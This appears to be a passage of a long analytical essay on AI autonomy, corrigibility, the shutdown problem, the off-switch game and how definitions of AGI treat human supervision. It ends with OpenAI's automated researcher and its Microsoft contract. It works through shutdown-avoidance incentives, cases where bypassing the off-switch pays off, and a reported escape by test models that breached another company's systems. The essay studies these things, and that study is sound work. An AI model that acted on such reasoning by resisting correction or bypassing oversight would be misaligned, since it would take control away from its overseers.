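Once the AI chose the means, participants saw it as the main cause. Letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change the causal ratings. This suggests they cared less about the AI's overall autonomy than about who decided to commit the crime. The design can't fully separate these two factors, because only the user who specifies the hacking asks for something illegal.

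Participants judged people more harshly than AI for the same decision. In a follow-up study, an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack. Participants gave the person a causal rating of about 92, compared with 79.5 for the AI that had made the same choice. Another study added a developer who had skipped security tests. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but ratings of the user fell, even though the user in this version had left the system unsupervised. Participants were reacting to one invented crime, and a court with real evidence might decide differently.

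Overseers can also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. If users feel less responsible for agents that choose their own methods, and observers also consider those users less responsible, users may have less reason to supervise the agents. Companies would then need to assign that responsibility explicitly before anything goes wrong.

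### A system that accepts correction

Even an alert, well-trained overseer depends on the system to stop when told. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Such a system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other agents.

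Agents that pursue a goal aren't disposed to accept shutdown by default. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the reason as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent can achieve more of almost any goal if it stays switched on, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct.

Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function, a numerical measure of what an agent is trying to achieve, that would make the agent shut down when someone presses a button. The function should not lead the agent to prevent or cause the press. The agent should do its normal job unless the button is pressed, and any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands.

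An agent rewarded for shutting down when someone presses its button may still have an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. If shutdown is worth only 4, the agent expects 7 on average, so it would give up 1 to prevent the press and end up with 9. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Making both outcomes worth 10 removes both incentives in this simple case, but the agent is then merely indifferent to the button. Soares and colleagues had not shown that any proposal met all their requirements.

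In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that the difficulty is general. Agents that meet a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, or to get them to press it, even when the agents have to give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replies that agents that care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to meet all those conditions, because they wouldn't be indifferent to whether they had tried to dodge an order. That reply is reasonable for agents whose training has succeeded, but people need the button most when training has failed, and the agent may then care very little about their preferences.

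### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, suggested making the agent unsure of what people want. In their game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to permit it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is valuable for the person but doesn't know the action's value, U. Being switched off has a value of 0.

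Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely the robot thinks they are. If the robot defers to a rational person who knows U, that person permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. In every possible case this is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same must be true of the averages:

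E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad. The robot gains by waiting because the person's decision carries information about U, so it doesn't need to value obedience. A random interruption, such as a lightning strike, would not carry that information.

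Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an action is worth 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −20, while a blocked action is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because that person blocks every bad action. If the person makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But if the robot is 99 percent sure the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7, and deferring to the same fallible person is worth only 7.88.

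| Robot's choice | Value if 60 percent sure | Value if 99 percent sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a person who errs a fifth of the time | 3.2 | 7.88 |

The more confident a robot is in its own judgment, the less often a person can err before the robot does better by ignoring them. At 60 percent confidence, deferring is the best choice as long as the person errs less than about 43 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the person has to err less than about 2 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a model where people mostly err when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off-switch.

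If the robot's confidence is justified, ignoring the person produces better results. But if it is 99 percent sure when the true chance is only 60 percent, it will act at once, for an average result of −2, when deferring would have brought 3.2. The robot has no incentive to accept correction in this case, even though correction would help a lot. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because an underconfident robot is ineffective, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from.

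More capable systems will often have good reason to be more confident. If Bainbridge is right, their overseers will also get less practice and may make more mistakes. Both changes give the systems less reason to defer to them, so oversight that relies on a system's uncertainty could weaken as the system improves. Better tools for overseers would help, because the fewer mistakes overseers make, the more confident a system can be and still have good reason to defer to them.

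The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0.

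If the AI always waits, the person's best policy is to permit the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Even a perfectly rational person would therefore gain from an AI that sometimes bypasses the off-switch. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the AI defer less under the best policy, although a person who knows everything the AI knows can always have the final say without lowering the average payoff.

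Other objections concern what the robot learns. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring would reveal people's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information could disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. They imagine an AI whose programmers tell it to maximize people's internal satisfaction and leave it to discover what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. The AI is uncertain about the facts but not about the mistaken instruction, which is what the programmers need to correct. A corrigible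 system would have to let people correct even the rule it uses to decide what they want.

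## How definitions of AGI treat autonomy

A system that accepts correction can still be extremely capable. For example, a system could outperform 99 percent of skilled adults at nearly every non-physical task, including learning new skills and running projects that take months. Its developers could still build it to ask a person's permission before any consequential act, such as moving a large sum of money, deleting records or sending a contract. It would work alone between these requests and wait if nobody answered one.

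Some definitions of AGI require autonomy, some grade it separately from capability, some say it isn't required, and some don't mention it. Whether a system that asks for permission counts as AGI therefore depends on the definition. A definition that requires autonomy could exclude the system, even though asking for permission doesn't make it less capable.

### Definitions that require autonomy

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't define "highly autonomous". In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to use any influence it gains over "AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoid harmful "uses of AI or AGI". If people can deploy and use a system, it is presumably not beyond their control, though this leaves open how closely they may supervise it.

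Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that surveys of AI researchers define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines" can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Unaided" excludes a machine that needs a person to do part of the job, but it is less clear whether it excludes one that needs a person only to approve or reject its work.

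Small differences in wording seem to matter a lot in these surveys. In 2023, respondents' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, but full automation of labor did not reach even odds until 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Many respondents would probably give earlier dates now, but the gap suggests that a word like "unaided" could also shift forecasts considerably.

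In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman proposes a practical test instead of a definition. An AI would get $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns "with minimal oversight". But Suleyman expects a person to give approval at various points, open the bank account and sign the contracts. This is the only one of the tests and definitions requiring autonomy that explicitly allows human approvals.

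Fortune (2023) described the test as a measure of an AI's ability to set goals, plan and carry out complex tasks. But the AI would set only subgoals, because a person tells it to make $1 million. Passing would not show that a system is AGI. According to a press report quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, Suleyman offered "artificial capable intelligence" as a nearer and more meaningful goal than AGI.

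In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) ranks AI systems from level 0, a fixed script, to level 4, "full AGI", and level 5, superintelligence. He scores each system between 0 and 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning and memory. A system needs an autonomy score of at least 0.60 to reach level 2, 0.75 for level 3 and 0.90 for level 4.

The autonomy score counts uninterrupted actions. For each task, Chojecki divides the number of actions the system takes without interruption, *a*, by a cap, *H*, and treats anything above 1 as 1. The score is the average over all tasks, before a final step that rescales it between a baseline and a target:

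A = average of min(*a*/*H*, 1)

This formula doesn't take success into account. If the cap is 100 actions, an agent that fixes a bug in 20 actions without help scores 0.2 on that task, while an agent that takes 100 actions without help and fixes nothing scores 1. In Chojecki's illustration, which uses invented numbers, a scripted bot scores 0.98 for autonomy and 0.06 for generality. Level 0 requires an autonomy score of 0.95 on scripted tasks, which is higher than the requirement for full AGI. The other axes keep the bot at the bottom of the scale, but a high autonomy score is not evidence that a system works well alone. Chojecki also recommends reporting the share of tasks that a system completes without human intervention, which is closer to what most people would mean by autonomy but doesn't affect the score.

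Chojecki doesn't specify whether a pause for approval counts as an interruption. If it does, an agent that asks permission after every 50 actions might score only 0.5 on a long task. Scores like that would keep it from reaching level 2, even if it never made a mistake.

The scale is less ambiguous about systems that modify themselves. It credits each improvement in proportion to how much of the process ran without people, giving equal weight to proposing, implementing and validating the change. In Chojecki's example, a change that raises a system's capability by 0.04 earns 0.036 because people had only a minimal role in approving it. If people had carried out all the acceptance checks, the same change would have earned at most 0.027. A developer can therefore raise a system's score by removing human checks on self-modification, which is probably where they matter most.

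The same paper contains a more useful measure, the "delegability frontier", which plots the best quality of work a system can achieve with each amount of human intervention allowed. The approval-seeking system would get full credit for excellent work if the amount allowed covered its requests, and the plot would also show how much quality it lost when less was allowed. But the levels don't depend on this frontier, and Chojecki did not test any real systems with it.

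In 2007, Goertzel and Pennachin included "autonomous self-control" in their definition of AGI, although they were mostly describing how a mind is organized. The physicist Anthony Aguirre treats autonomy as a defining property of AGI, alongside generality and intelligence.

### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade autonomy on a separate scale from AGI. After reviewing nine existing definitions or tests, from the Turing test to OpenAI's Charter, they concluded that AGI should depend on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks for which it reaches a given standard.

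Morris and colleagues set five levels of performance for AI systems. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare the system with fluent, literate adults. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", although it already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level.

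"Levels of AGI" argues that a system able to do the required tasks should count as AGI even if it is never deployed. This is one of the paper's objections to the definition in OpenAI's Charter, since the law or ethical concerns may keep a system from doing valuable work that it is able to do. By the same reasoning, a system that can do the tasks would still be AGI if it had to ask permission first.

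"Levels of AGI" defines six levels of autonomy that describe how people and AI work together. For each level, it predicts how capable a system would probably need to be before people could use it that way.

| Level of autonomy | Division of work | Capability that would probably unlock it | A new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | A person does everything | None | None |
| 1, tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
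| 2, consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust |
| 3, collaborator | A person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided attachment to an AI |
| 4, expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5, agent | AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment |

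These names are easy to confuse with those on Feng and colleagues' scale, where "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the user rather than the AI.

Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability "unlocks" new ways of using AI but doesn't determine which one people choose. In their example, people in a world with excellent self-driving cars might still want a car with no automation to teach a new driver, hold a driving test, enjoy a weekend drive or cope with failed sensors. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and never let it act autonomously, or give it more autonomy in some settings than in others.

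The predictions in the table are untested, and practice has not matched them exactly. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to require a system at the 99th percentile across most tasks, but companies already let less uniformly capable agents do software work unattended. Morris and colleagues did allow for this, noting that a general system is likely to be uneven and may be ready for more autonomy on its best tasks. Giving a system one rating for capability and one for autonomy can therefore hide large differences between tasks.

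Their framework also makes knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help one of the "key prerequisites" for generality. This reverses the usual assumption that asking shows a lack of ability. A system that never asks will sometimes guess wrongly what its user wants, which most employers would consider a weakness in a human worker. Morris and colleagues assume that even at the highest level of autonomy, the system can act as people intend without continuous oversight and still "knows when to consult humans".

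But asking for help is different from asking for permission. A system asks for help when it is unsure, whereas the imagined system has to ask permission to delete records even when it is certain, and correct, that it should delete them. Knowing when to ask for help is a skill that a test could measure. The permission rule reflects a decision about who has the final say, and a very capable system could follow it or ignore it. Levels of AGI gives credit for the skill but neither requires nor penalizes the rule.

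Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark, so whoever builds one will have to decide whether a system may ask questions partway through a task. That decision will affect the system's performance level, which makes capability and autonomy harder to separate in a test than in a definition.

### Definitions that leave autonomy out

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the score, and 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent,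 and both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

A system could earn full marks on these tests without ever acting on its own. The examiner sets the questions, and "planning" means devising a sequence of actions toward a specific goal, not carrying them out. Needing human approval would not even lower the score for speed, which covers things like reading quickly and reacting to a signal.

Hendrycks and colleagues define kinds of AI that can act independently separately from AGI. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. They note that strategically important kinds of AI like these could arrive before or after AGI. This separation is helpful for anyone worried about loss of control, because a fairly narrow system that copies itself and resists removal could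 be dangerous long before it has the visual reasoning of an educated adult. The drawback is that one could learn little about how much a system can do unsupervised from the fact that it meets their definition of AGI.

The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues compares AI with people on ten cognitive faculties. Its cognitive profile covers what a system can do, so it excludes propensities, which are what a system tends to do, such as its willingness to take risks. Burnell and colleagues still consider propensities critical for decisions about deployment. A habit of asking permission would be a propensity, so it would not count for or against a system in the profile.

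The framework does count some related abilities, including setting and maintaining goals, knowing one's own limitations and estimating how likely an action is to succeed. It does not list asking a person for help, even though Morris and Legg worked on both this framework and Levels of AGI. A system that recognized its limits and carried on regardless could score as well for self-knowledge as one that stopped to ask. The framework also includes persuasion and deception, which Burnell and colleagues say could be harmful in some contexts. If the imagined system is better at both than 99 percent of people, the person approving its requests may need another way to check what it tells them.

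### Definitions that don't mention a supervisor

Many definitions don't address autonomy at all. Morris and colleagues quote the roboticist Murray Shanahan, who defines AGI as AI that can learn to perform "as broad a range of tasks as a human", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asks for resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence. Neither definition specifies whether a person may watch or help the system. Marcus' "resourcefulness" comes closest to addressing autonomy, since a resourceful worker overcomes most obstacles without asking for help.

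Two more technical accounts of intelligence also say nothing directly about supervision, but it is possible to work out where a supervisor would fit. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of an agent's intelligence, Υ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

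A supervisor could be part of the environment and answer questions, block actions or hand out the rewards. Asking the supervisor for approval takes time. Suppose an environment lasts ten steps and gives a reward of 0.1 for each useful action. An agent that asks before every action spends half its steps asking and earns 0.5 instead of 1. But if a single bad action would end the game, and the supervisor can recognize it, asking could easily be worth the time. In environments with nobody to ask, an agent that waits for an answer earns nothing, so a strict approval rule would tend to lower its score. Alternatively, an evaluator could treat the machine and its supervisor together as the agent. The score would then measure the intelligence of the team, including the supervisor's contribution.

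François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. Under this definition, a supervisor would matter as a source of information. If a person explains how a puzzle works, a fair evaluator should count the explanation as part of the system's experience. Even a refusal to approve an answer can be a hint, because the system learns from it that the answer is wrong. Permission to spend money or delete files would make no difference, since solving a puzzle involves neither.

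### Is the approval-seeking system AGI?

| Definition or measure | Treatment of autonomy | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Required | Unclear, because "highly autonomous" has no stated meaning |
| Expert surveys | Required ("unaided") | Probably not, because it must beat workers at every task, including on cost |
| Suleyman's test | Required, with some approvals | It could pass, but this would not make it AGI |
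| Chojecki's scale | Required, with numerical thresholds | Not clear; it depends partly on whether approvals count as interruptions |
| Levels of AGI | Graded separately | Yes, as a Virtuoso AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Left out | Yes, if it has no gap in the ten abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues | Left out | Very likely, if it is strong in all ten faculties |
| Shanahan, Marcus | Not mentioned | Probably |
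| Legg and Hutter | Not mentioned | No verdict, because the measure has no threshold for AGI |
| Chollet | Not mentioned | No verdict without knowing how efficiently it learns |

The survey definition would probably exclude the system even without the approval rule, because the definition requires machines to beat human workers at every task, including physical work, while the system outperforms 99 percent of skilled adults at nearly every task. The rule makes it slightly harder to qualify, because the machines must also do the work more cheaply and an employer would have to pay the person who grants approval.

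The Charter is the hardest case. In ordinary speech, people can be highly autonomous and still need permission for some things, as when a finance director needs the board's consent for a large acquisition. On that reading, a system should qualify as highly autonomous if it rarely has to ask for approval. But how often it has to ask depends on the work. A historian's research assistant might go for weeks without doing anything consequential enough to need approval, whereas a system that manages hospital prescriptions might need it every few minutes. The same system could therefore seem highly autonomous in one occupation and closely supervised in another. In a job like currency trading, a system that has to wait for approval might also no longer outperform people.

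If the developers then deleted the approval rule, the system's capabilities would stay the same, but it would have a stronger claim to be AGI under the Charter and perhaps under Chojecki's scale. By these definitions, a laboratory could move closer to AGI just by supervising its system less. Hendrycks and colleagues' score and Burnell and colleagues' profile would not change, even though the system had probably become more dangerous. Only Morris and colleagues' framework would show both the unchanged capability and the greater autonomy, because the system would remain a Virtuoso AGI while its level of autonomy rose from about 4 to 5.

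### Why the Charter gets only partial credit

Aguilera Briones developed the DAF-AGI framework to assess whether a definition could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. It rates definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether they can be turned into a test, require breadth, are explicit about autonomy, specify whom or what to compare the system with, and keep the same meaning over time. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. The ratings are one person's judgment, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent raters have yet to try the framework.

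The autonomy criterion is whether a definition states clearly that autonomous goal-setting is required, excluded or graded. None of these positions scores higher than the others, so a definition under which a system can qualify just by responding well to prompts could score as high as one that requires a system to set its own goals. A definition that doesn't address autonomy scores low, because the people judging a claim of AGI would not know whether performance in response to prompts was enough.

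Levels of AGI addresses autonomy most clearly, since it grades autonomy separately and explains how. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and Chollet's account are less clear. Neither says outright that AGI doesn't require autonomy, though a reader can infer it. A generic definition of AGI as AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks is the least clear about autonomy.

The Charter also gets a partial score, which is surprising for a definition that begins with the words "highly autonomous". Aguilera Briones gives two reasons. In the main discussion, Aguilera Briones argues that replacing a worker presupposes some position on autonomy, which a reader can recover from the definition although it is "unstated". This is hard to accept, because the Charter does name autonomy. The better reason, given in the appendix, is that the Charter "states no verifiable condition". Two judges could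 agree on every fact about the approval-seeking system and still disagree about whether it is highly autonomous, and the Charter provides no way to settle the disagreement. Morris and colleagues quote "highly autonomous" in their review of definitions but don't discuss it.

A numerical threshold alone would not make OpenAI's "highly autonomous" criterion clear. If OpenAI required a system to complete 95 percent of its tasks without human intervention, judges could test that, but they would still need to know whether granting permission counts as an intervention. They would also need to know whether the system must choose its own goals, which is what the criterion is supposed to be about. Chojecki's scale has exact thresholds for autonomy but does not settle how to classify a system that seeks approval.

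DAF-AGI is somewhat inconsistent on this point, because its criterion concerns autonomous goal-setting but its detailed scoring rule refers to autonomy in general. Levels of AGI benefits from the broader wording, since its autonomy levels mostly describe who leads the work, and an AI can lead a project whose goal came entirely from a person. If the criterion covered only goal-setting, a partial score might be fairer. A fully explicit definition would have to specify which kind of autonomy it means, how to measure it, and whether asking permission counts against a system.

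Until OpenAI clarifies "highly autonomous", the phrase's meaning depends on who interprets it. The audit found that the Charter names nobody to certify that a system is AGI and provides for no outside verification or appeal. The expert panel in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft might well have had to decide what the phrase means, but since that arrangement ended, the decision has been OpenAI's alone.

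## What AI laboratories say they are building

OpenAI can now interpret "highly autonomous" as it likes, so its concrete plans are probably a better guide to what it is building than its Charter, which describes what the company eventually hopes to achieve. A concrete target has a date and some way of telling whether engineers have met it.

### From a five-stage scale to an automated researcher

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale for tracking progress toward AGI. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) lists the levels: conversational chatbots (level 1), human-level problem solving (level 2), agents that can take actions (level 3), AI that can aid in invention (level 4), and AI that can do the work of an entire organization (level 5). Executives reportedly told employees that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2.

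Goldman pointed out that the term AGI doesn't appear on the scale, so nobody could tell whether OpenAI would declare AGI at level 4, at level 5 or later. Autonomy doesn't have a clear place on the scale either, because the levels mostly rank kinds of work and include little about how closely people would supervise it. An agent that sends one email and an agent that runs a project for a month both take actions, so both could be at level 3. Level 4 sounds less autonomous than level 3, since an AI can aid in invention just by answering an inventor's questions. Level 5 sounds the most autonomous, but organizations normally answer to owners and a board, and an AI that did all the work of an organization could answer to them too.

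OpenAI next set a narrower target, an automated researcher that could generate new ideas. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed building one in September 2025 in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The following month, Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for a full automated researcher. By the spring of 2026, the company had made this project its "North Star" for the next few years, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026).

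Research is only one occupation, so a system that did it perfectly would still be far from outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". But this researcher's job would be to improve AI, including its own successors, and that could speed up progress on every other kind of work. OpenAI calls this process recursive self-improvement (RSI). Willison (2026) joked that RSI seemed to be the company's "new AGI".

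In a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Pachocki said he would distinguish the intern from the full researcher by "the span of time that we would have it work mostly autonomously", or by how specific its instructions had to be. An intern might receive a particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently. He didn't expect to have a system that year that people could simply tell to "go solve alignment", although he thought OpenAI might get there at some point.

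The two parts of this criterion are closely connected. Pachocki observed that if a math problem takes a year to solve, what to do on the first day is an open-ended question, even when everyone agrees on what would count as a solution. A system that works alone for a long time therefore has to choose many of its own intermediate goals, however precise its instructions are. It also has to judge whether it is making progress, which Pachocki named as one of the main research challenges. A large part of a research supervisor's job is deciding whether a half-finished project is worth continuing, so a system that works longer between check-ins has to make some of those judgments itself.

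Pachocki's criterion is also partly about trust. How long people "would have" a system work depends on how long it can work and on how long they are willing to leave it alone. OpenAI could lengthen that time by improving the system or by becoming more willing to leave it unsupervised, and the criterion doesn't distinguish between the two. It also allows for monitoring, since a researcher could leave an agent to work for a month and still read its logs every morning.

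In March 2026, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that AI could now finish over a weekend experiments that used to take a week of coding, The Decoder reported. He was willing to delegate experiments to AI, but he didn't think it was good enough to "take the reins and design the whole thing".

### OpenAI assesses its intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. It defined a research intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) noted that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. Because OpenAI assessed itself, its definition needs a close reading, though the result may still be right.

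Under this definition, an agent that needs correction several times can still qualify, because the description includes "human direction". The intern goal is therefore closer to an evaluation in which a person is available to help than to an unassisted one. It is easier to meet than a goal of finishing the same tasks alone, and closer to how most employers would use such a system.

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday attracted the most attention. As recently as May, the research organization's agents had run for less time in total than its people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves, and those hours might produce a week's worth of code or nothing usable. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day, which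 goes further than OpenAI did. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned readers about what the number may sound like.

The post's other figures show rapid but uneven adoption. In mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, although the company acknowledges that its available computing power had also grown a lot.

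OpenAI also reports that fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help. Attendance had fallen at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team had stopped holding them. This probably saves a lot of time, but it may also mean that fewer people hear when something odd happens in an experiment.

The best evidence about autonomy is the share of tasks that needed a person. From January to July, agents' success rates generally rose at each level of difficulty, measured by how long the task would take a person. But the agents still needed "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. In the text of the post, OpenAI gives an intervention rate only for successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, over half of which involved an intervention. Those tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in its definition of an intern. If the need for steering rises with complexity,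 the rate for multi-day tasks is probably higher.

By Pachocki's criterion, this suggests that the intern had a fairly short autonomous span. It doesn't establish how short, because a clarifying remark and a complete rescue each count as one intervention. Some researchers may also have stepped in to save time or because they had changed their minds, when the agent would have finished without help. To find out how long agents could have worked alone, OpenAI would have to let some run without intervention and compare the results.

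### A changed goal or a changed description?

OpenAI's stated aim of a researcher "that can work under human supervision" sounds more cautious than the "highly autonomous systems" in its Charter. Journalists probably caused a similar apparent change in descriptions of OpenAI's planned intern, from an "autonomous AI research intern" in March to an automated intern under human direction by September. Gear Live quotes Altman as having promised an "automated research intern" from the start.

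One test of whether the goal has changed is what would count as missing it. Suppose that in March 2028 OpenAI has a system that does excellent research by methods nobody at the company can follow. OpenAI has failed if supervision is part of the goal, but it has succeeded, and has a separate problem, if supervision only describes how the company expects to use the system.

Most of the evidence suggests that only the description changed. The 2028 deadline has not moved, and the intern's tasks are still a few days long. Pachocki had already said in April that people would have to give the intern specific ideas, so human direction was part of the plan before the post. A system that "can" work under supervision may also be able to work without it. OpenAI also treats interventions as a sign of what agents can't yet do. It doesn't report how well researchers understood their agents' work or how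 often they caught a serious mistake, which one would want to know if supervision were part of the target.

Some evidence also suggests a real change. The post appeared less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI says that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily make rapid RSI worth pursuing, and that the decision to proceed must depend on democratic choices and on OpenAI's ability to preserve human control. It also admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

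Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, on the same day. As Kahn reported, he argued that the core challenge was getting to automated AI research while keeping people "a part of the continued improvement process", rather than just getting there. He expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Being "a part of" the process is a weak requirement, however, because someone who only reads a weekly summary could meet it and may have no power to change the process.

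OpenAI seems to have kept its goal and added a condition on how to reach it. The condition could matter a great deal, but only if the company is willing to miss its 2028 deadline to meet it. OpenAI hasn't said how much supervision it has in mind, but Pachocki's criterion implies that the full researcher will have less supervision than the intern, and Kahn interpreted the plan the same way.

### The contract with Microsoft

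Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, the arrival of AGI once had large financial consequences, so both companies had a strong reason to define it carefully. The idea goes back to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner. At first, OpenAI decided for itself whether it had reached AGI. According to the company's description of its structure, which Goldman quoted in 2024, its board "determines when we've attained AGI", and Microsoft's licenses would not cover AGI.

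This arrangement let OpenAI decide whether it had reached AGI, even though it stood to gain from the decision. It could have ended Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would have had to argue about the meaning of "highly autonomous". The $100 billion profit test in the 2023 agreement, which became public only through a press report on documents given to investors, was much harder to manipulate this way. It was also a strange test of intelligence, because a brilliant system that nobody would pay for could not pass it, while a fairly narrow one might if it dominated a large enough market.

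The expert panel announced in October 2025 was meant to check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but the definition appears in none of the public statements that Willison collected. The panel might therefore have applied the profit test, the Charter's wording or something else.

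The clause apparently ended two months later, when Microsoft and OpenAI amended their terms again. Their announcement doesn't mention AGI, and The Decoder reported that the clause was gone. The new terms give Microsoft a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and cap OpenAI's total revenue-sharing payments.

None of the published terms made a payment depend on how independently a system worked. When the companies needed a test that could settle a dispute over money, they reportedly chose one that did not include autonomy. This is some evidence that the phrase "highly autonomous" has had little practical effect, at least outside the laboratory, though a vague phrase can still influence researchers.

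### The "AGI era"

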